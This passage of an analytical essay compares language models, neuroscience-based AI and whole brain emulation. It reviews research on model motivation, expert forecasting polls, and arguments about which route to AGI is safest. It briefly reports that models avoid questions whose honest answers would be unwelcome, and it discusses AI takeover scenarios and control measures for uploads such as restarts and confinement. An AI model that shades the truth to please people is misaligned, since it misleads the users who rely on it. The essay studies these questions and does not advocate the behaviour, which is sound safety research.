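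This unevenness shows that an AI can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, as Chalmers expected. It is much weaker evidence about how the AI thinks, partly because the tests measure more than thinking. Anthropic found that a model's success with robots depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Earlier models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. *Robot-Use Agents* also points to long delays between commands. A physicist who had to steer a three-fingered robot by writing code, with a pause after every command, might also struggle.

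Some tasks that language models fail, such as handling laundry, are hard for robots whatever controls them. 量子位 notes that systems designed for robots usually manage simple grasping but do much worse with tools and soft objects. Two months after GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6%, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2% on the same tasks. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in the test. Because scores doubled so quickly, the earlier low score probably reflects a gap in training more than a permanent feature of the model.

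How a model succeeds or fails can be more informative than its total score. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the physics problems, many of which rely on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of the field's literature, which no physicist could do. Some weaker models' mistakes look more like those people make. Two of these models applied a paper's formulas for five-dimensional space to a four-dimensional problem, as a careless student might.

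Another useful test is to reword a question. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that answer a question perfectly in one form and do poorly on it in another. If a model fails after a change that people would barely notice, it was probably not solving the problem the way people do.

Chandra and colleagues also noticed that when they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents concentrated on details that physicists find dull. This was only an impression, but it concerns what a system treats as worth doing, which is close to motivation.

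### Boredom, money and tiredness

A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence that its motivation resembles a person's. Its training text includes many people saying they are bored, and an instruction can make it say the same. *Don't Ask* (2026) includes a prompt that begins "You are a bored assistant" and asks for short, flat replies with little curiosity. A model that follows this prompt will seem bored whether or not anything inside it works like boredom. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares models' reports of their motivation with their choices, effort and performance.

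Boredom leads people to avoid or abandon repetitive work, and researchers can look for the same behavior in language models without deciding whether a machine feels anything. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 10 items or 20, and then do the version they chose. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and converting Roman numerals, and the creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms.

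When tedious and less tedious tasks required the same amount of writing, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the size of the difference was weakest when Wang and colleagues left out Google's Gemini models, but it was still 0.49. A general preference for short answers would not explain this trend, because more capable models wrote more when they were free to write anything.

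The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, such questions scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones. The chance of choosing the more comfortable question of two is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-310/400}} \approx 0.86.$$

Like people, the models dislike giving bad news. They may share a human motive, or the dislike may come from training, since developers train models partly on users' ratings and users may give low ratings to unwelcome truths. Other preferences, such as the models' reluctance to take on real estate tasks, have no obvious human counterpart.

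These choices are evidence that something in the models plays part of the role that boredom plays in us. They don't show that it is unpleasant, and Wang and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside. The preference may also belong only to the Assistant character that the network produces, since we would expect a character based on human writing to prefer metaphors to Roman numerals. The results are consistent with Sotala's suggestion that an AGI might not need boredom built in, because nobody built it into these models. But if models can acquire boredom from their training text, leaving it out may take more work than Sotala's wording implies.

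*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. Promising the models payment had no detectable effect on their performance, unlike with most employees. However, the models had no way to receive or spend the money, and a person who knew they would never be paid might ignore the promise too.

None of these experiments measures tiredness. To measure it, researchers could give a model similar problems for many hours and compare its early and late work. They would have to account for the growing record of the session, because a model may make more mistakes when it has more text to process. Clearing the record would remove this problem. But unless the model's connections had changed, it would also remove any effect of the earlier work, whereas a person who forgot their earlier work would still be tired.

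## Expert judgement: which route comes first and which is safest

No one has emulated a person, so nobody can compare an upload's motives with a language model's by experiment. People deciding which route to support have had to rely on expert judgement. Several groups have polled researchers about how general AI will arrive, and a smaller number of writers have argued about which route would be safest. Most of the safety arguments assume that a machine will have good values if it resembles us closely enough.

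### What experts expected to come first

The poll at the 2011 Oxford conference asked about the three routes most directly. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 32 answers to that question. Eight people thought emulation the most likely route to the first human-level machine, 12 chose a brain-inspired design and 12 chose a completely artificial one. If all three answers were equally popular among such people, each would get about 10.7 votes on average. A chi-squared test measures how far the actual votes are from that:

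$$\chi^2 = \frac{(8-10.67)^2 + (12-10.67)^2 + (12-10.67)^2}{10.67} \approx 1.0.$$

With three options, chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 61% of the time. The poll therefore gives no evidence that participants had a favourite, although 32 answers are too few to rule one out. It does show some doubt about emulation, because 24 of the 32 expected something else to come first. If each person had had a 50% chance of choosing emulation, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

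Even this result applies only to the people who answered. About 41% of conference attendees returned a form, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that some came in groups whose members probably shared the same views. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers did not differ significantly in the route they expected.

Two years earlier, 21 participants at an AGI conference in Washington had answered a longer questionnaire. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that no technique on the list had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best. The participants strongly agreed that builders should combine a wide range of approaches. This answer doesn't match any of the three routes, because a combined design could include parts borrowed from the brain, parts that people invented, or both.

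Some of the comments are more directly about whether AGI would resemble us. One participant thought it would be easier to build a powerful creative thinker than to imitate a human mind, because people get bored, lose concentration and care about sex, none of which helps with science. Another said that passing as human in conversation would take all the intelligence of a Nobel-winning scientist plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. Neither foresaw that programs trained on human writing would pick up many human habits without anyone having to add them.

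The largest of these polls took place in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs, and people could choose as many as they liked. These are some of the 17 options:

| Approach | Share who chose it |
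|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The figure for emulation depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. In their poll, 46% of respondents from two AGI conferences in Oxford chose emulation, but none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did. The conference participants also replied at a higher rate, 65% compared with 29%, and cast about two thirds of all the votes for emulation.

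Someone could also vote for emulation without expecting it to come first, if they thought research on it might produce useful algorithms along the way. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the particular options, which they included partly to make people think about the problem before giving a date.

They also published the results of a poll taken at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 45 of 89 voters chose either "within the next 100 years or more" or "never". That pessimism counts more against neuroscience-based design than against emulation, since Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation roadmap was meant to work without a full understanding of the brain.

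### How the forecasts have turned out

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and none is an emulation. Müller and Bostrom's survey listed all three main ingredients of these systems (neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware), but fewer than 40% of respondents chose each one. More respondents chose cognitive science, which has contributed much less to the systems' design. So far, the highly cited researchers who did not choose emulation have been more accurate about it than the AGI enthusiasts.

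The Oxford poll is harder to score because language models partly fit both "substantially inspired by biology" and "completely artificial", and because people still disagree about whether any system has reached the human level described in the question.

Emulation has fallen behind partly because expectations about other kinds of AI have changed. In the Oxford poll, the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, which left decades for brain scanning to catch up. More recent surveys listed by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, show how quickly such expectations can change. The median date was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, when 1,714 people answered. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts expert forecasts for a human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, while its author expects AGI within 20 years and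 probably within five to ten.

The memo quotes Max Schons, who co-led the 2025 report on emulation and guesses that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s but could take 20 to 50 years longer. It would probably model a generic human brain rather than a particular person's, and be unable to form new memories. If AGI came first and took over the research, the memo estimates that a faithful emulation would still take at least six months and more likely over a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it.

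### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's curve

The route that experts expect to come first could be one they would rather avoid on safety grounds. Eth reports that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), ranked neuroscience-based AGI as the most dangerous of the three routes. Such a machine would be messier than a de novo design, so engineers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that an upload would inherit. An upload might be even messier, but its makers wouldn't need to install values from scratch.

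Eth turns this into a curve. As a design becomes more like a human brain, it becomes messier and so less safe. Once it is very similar, it begins to contain human values, and safety rises again. The result looks like a J, with de novo AGI at the left end, neuroscience-based AGI at the bottom and emulation at the top right. If $x$ is similarity to the brain, from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{safety}(x) = H(x) - M(x),$$

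where $H$ is the benefit of human values and $M$ is the cost of messiness.

Eth gives no numbers, but invented ones show what the safety ranking depends on. Let $x$ be how closely a design follows the brain, from 0 for a de novo design to 1 for an emulation, and suppose messiness reduces safety by $4x$. If human values appear only near the end, adding, say, $6x^4$, safety is 0 for a de novo design, about −1.6 for a halfway design and 2 for an emulation. If they appear steadily, adding $6x$, the halfway design scores 1 and is safer than the de novo one. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that a machine can share much of the brain's design without sharing much of its compassion.

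Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part makes that assumption plausible, because engineers could copy the learning part without the steering part. It also suggests an exception, since a design that copied the drives behind compassion, and little else, might be safer than one that was much more like the brain overall. On this view, safety depends on which parts the builders copy, which a single scale of similarity doesn't measure.

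Another reason language models are hard to place on the curve is that they are messy, unlike Eth's relatively tidy de novo AGI, and have learned a great deal about human values from text despite having little of the brain's structure. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that this knowledge makes an emulation unnecessary as a model of what people value. But an AI can know what people value without sharing those values, as in Wentworth's example of an AI that could take over the world to put a strawberry on a plate.

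### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom and Eth agree that neuroscience-based AGI is the worst of the three routes, but they disagree about the other two. According to Eth, Bostrom seems to prefer that de novo AGI come first because it will eventually be the most powerful kind. The brain's architecture limits how far anyone can improve an emulation but doesn't limit a de novo design. People will therefore have to survive the arrival of de novo AGI whatever they build before it, and starting with emulation would only add a second dangerous transition.

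Eth replies that the first transition could make the second much safer. Let $g$ be the chance that things go well if de novo AGI comes first, $e$ the chance that the arrival of emulation goes well, and $g'$ the chance that de novo AGI then goes well in a world that already has uploads. Emulation first is the better order if

$$e \times g' > g.$$

How much $g'$ has to exceed $g$ depends on how low $g$ is. At a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, the estimated chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first was about 14%. With $g = 0.14$ and an 80% chance that emulation goes well, uploads would need to raise the later chance, $g'$, only to 17.5%. But someone who thinks de novo AGI has a 90% chance of going well should reject emulation first if emulation still has an 80% chance, because even a perfect second transition would leave the total at 80%. People may therefore disagree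 about the order of the routes largely because they disagree about how dangerous de novo AGI is.

Eth expects $e$ to be high for several reasons. The world already contains billions of people with human-level intelligence, and none has taken over. An upload would have trouble improving its own tangled brain quickly, so people would have time to stop a dangerous one. Psychologists and psychiatrists could look for antisocial tendencies in an upload before anyone gave it power. The brain also tolerates small errors.

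The last of these claims is doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes how neurons respond from moment to moment from the rules by which they change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment behaviour seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, but the rules of change look much more delicate. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and a single small difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem like the original in an interview on the first day but then drift away, and the memo's author thinks it could end up "effectively drunk or insane".

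### Would uploads have enough time?

The argument that uploads would make $g'$ much larger than $g$ relies mostly on speed. Anna Salamon, who made the case with Carl Shulman in Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, imagined two countries racing to build AI. If the leader is four years ahead and its uploads think a thousand times faster than people, the uploads have the equivalent of 4,000 years to work on safety before the other country catches up. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that uploads might typically run at about that speed, and adds that such fast uploads could give an AI far more feedback about human values than ordinary people could.

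The memo estimates that a brain simulation could run at no more than about five times human speed on current hardware. The simulation has to update the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one update before they start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update, and calculation takes about 11 of those. At a thousand times human speed, they would have 0.1 microseconds, which is less time than a signal takes to travel from one chip to another and back. Salamon's four-year lead would be worth 20 years of thought at five times human speed, compared with 4,000 years at a thousand times.

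Each upload would also need about 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to

$$20{,}000 \times \$2 = \$40{,}000 \text{ an hour},$$

or $8,000 for each hour of thought at five times human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. The figures are rough, and the author produced many of them with help from the AI model Claude. Hardware built specially for emulation might do much better, and Hanson was describing a mature technology, not the first machines. But uploads would be most useful for safety when emulation was new, and at that stage it would probably be slow and expensive.

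If AGI arrives first, as now seems likely, uploads can't help prepare for it. They could still help with the step from early AGI to much more powerful systems, but only if other developers waited for them. The memo therefore gives emulation a role mainly in a world that has agreed to pause AI development.

### Should anyone try to speed it up?

In the abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, Salamon reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The workshop after the 2011 summit advised against speeding up emulation. The two groups were answering different questions, so their views don't necessarily conflict. Someone can believe that emulation would be the safest thing to have first and still think that funding it would do harm.

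One reason is that money spent on emulation might produce brain-like AI instead. Emulation needs fast computers, good brain scans and an understanding of how neurons compute, and Salamon pointed out that all three also help people to build brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be "quite bad", and that most research would end up in that range.

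This possibility can cancel the advantage of emulation. Suppose that a programme aimed at emulation has an even chance of producing neuroscience-based AGI first, and that this goes well only 5% of the time. Suppose also that emulation itself goes well 80% of the time, and that uploads then raise the chance of a good outcome from de novo AGI to 30%. The chance of a good outcome is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.145,$$

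which is almost the same as the workshop's 14% for de novo AI. All the inputs except the 14% are invented, but they show how uploads could double the chance of success at the last step and still make almost no difference overall.

Timing was the deciding consideration for participants in the 2011 workshop. They thought that work on emulation would bring superintelligent machines of some kind sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Readers of the workshop's report noticed that the same reasoning counts against speeding up de novo AI, and the Singularity Institute, which had published the report, agreed. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the organisers had gathered participants' opinions, so the 14% is better taken as a sign of the group's worry than as a measurement.

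Eth thinks that research on nanoscale probes, which Eth considers necessary for emulation, could help even though it would also speed up neuroscience-based AGI. Emulation and neuroscience-based AGI rely on similar knowledge, so they would probably arrive close together, while de novo AGI could come much earlier or later. If neuroscience-based AGI were due two years before emulation and 15 years after de novo AGI, probes that brought emulation forward by three years relative to both would put it ahead of neuroscience-based AGI but still behind de novo AGI. However, the probes would then not affect which kind of AGI people face first, and the recent record of AI looks a lot like this example.

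Forecasts of earlier AGI have nevertheless made some people more interested in emulation. In 2024 Sandberg and others hosted a Foresight Institute workshop on whether neurotechnology could advance fast enough to reduce the risk from unaligned AGI. Its announcement, *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2024), describes emulation as a promising source of "human-aligned software intelligence".

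The memo estimates how much such an effort could achieve. It supposes that a global pause on AI development has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, and that emulation takes $T$ months to develop. Finishing $\Delta$ months sooner helps only if the pause would have ended in the time saved, which has a probability of roughly

$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}.$$

This gain is largest when $h = 1/T$. The author guesses that spending $100 million before AGI arrives would save about 0.3 months out of 12, so the gain is at most $0.3/(12e)$, or about 0.9%. It is smaller if the pause is very stable or very fragile. The calculation leaves out any benefit that doesn't depend on a pause. However, the 0.3-month guess would have to be much too low for emulation to become a promising emergency measure.

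### Making AI human-like on purpose

Builders could also try to give an AI the advantages of a human mind without copying a person. In the abstract of a talk, *Minds Like Ours*, Shanahan argues that an AI engineered from first principles would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict, and therefore hard to control, especially if it could redesign itself. An alternative is to make AI human-like as well as human-level, most obviously by basing its architecture on the brain's. Sotala has a more limited version of this idea, that an AI with human-like rules for forming concepts might share our concepts.

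Shanahan's suggestion is close to the route that Bostrom ranked last, but both can be right if they have different machines in mind. Byrnes's example of a brain-like learner that only wants to enrich a company would be Bostrom's worst case. A brain-like learner that also had whatever makes people care about each other would be closer to Shanahan's hope. Neuroscientists don't yet know how to build the second kind, and a project that tried could easily produce the first.

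In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose finding out how the brain does particular useful things and building only those into AI. They accept that people fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, so a complete copy of the brain would reproduce our faults along with our strengths. They also prefer methods that improve safety without making AI much more capable, which partly answers the worry about half-finished emulation research.

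Their proposals would make AI resemble people in different ways. One is to build detailed models of the brain's sensory systems, work out why people are so hard to fool with altered images, and give machines the same robustness. Another is to train AI systems further on recordings of brain activity, so that they represent things more as people do. A third is to infer the brain's reward functions, meaning the goals that guide its learning. Only the third deals directly with motives. Human-like vision, for example, would make a self-driving car less likely to misread a road sign, but it wouldn't change how much weight the car gives to pedestrians' safety.

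Mineault and colleagues admit that many of these proposals are at a very early stage. It is also hard to know in advance which properties of the brain matter for safety. A simplified copy might leave out a crucial property, while a detailed copy would take many years to build and would include the brain's faults.

Shanahan also worries about the machine's own welfare. People might not want to create something that is "not only capable of empathy, but also capable of suffering". Empathy and suffering may be hard to separate if feeling for someone in pain depends on being able to feel pain. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that a morally acceptable course of AI development has to avoid both AI systems that threaten humanity and the mistreatment of AI systems that deserve moral consideration.

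The measures that would make uploads safe show how these aims can conflict. Salamon suggested that operators could test an upload repeatedly, restart it from a saved copy and confine it to a carefully chosen role. Few people would accept treating a human employee this way, and an upload would have nearly the same grounds for objecting. Salamon recognised that moral objections might rule out these measures. If uploads had the same rights as other people, operators would lose some of the control that was supposed to make uploads safer than de novo AI.

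### Does resemblance bring good values?

Bostrom, Eth, Salamon and Shanahan all expect some benefit from human-like motives. This is reasonable for an emulation of a kind person, because a sufficiently faithful copy should start out with the original's motives, but it also means that a copy of a cruel person should start out cruel. Eth accepts this and says that an upload would have human values only to the extent that the original person did.

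Safety therefore depends on who gets uploaded. Eth expects public debate to favour unusually ethical people, since more of us would want to upload someone better than ourselves than someone worse. That might hold for the first few uploads, but in the economy that Hanson describes, companies copy whichever uploads make the most money. Hanson expects these to be smart, patient and law-abiding, which would help with safety. But they might not be especially kind, and competition could push them to cut corners when they build de novo AGI.

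Even choosing a good person to upload might not be enough. People usually behave well among others of roughly equal power, who can refuse to cooperate with them or call the police. An upload with many copies of itself and access to important computer systems would be in a position no human has been in. The memo's author doubts that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in that position, and thinks developers can examine and test a language model more thoroughly than a simulated brain. Mineault and colleagues point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy that starts out the same as its original may still turn out differently.

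Uploads can also change in ways that people can't. Going back to a saved copy, which Sotala suggested as a cure for boredom, could also keep a decent person's values stable or keep a dictator's assistant loyal. Someone could also edit an upload to make it more intelligent, and the uploads might want this themselves. Eth expects them to avoid changes that would make them into people they didn't want to be, but they would have to recognise those changes in advance. If each change had a 1% chance of damaging an upload's values without anyone noticing, the chance of getting through 100 changes unharmed would be

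$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Salamon warned that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. Emulations may need such editing to keep up with de novo AI, so the most influential ones could be those that least resemble the people they were copied from.
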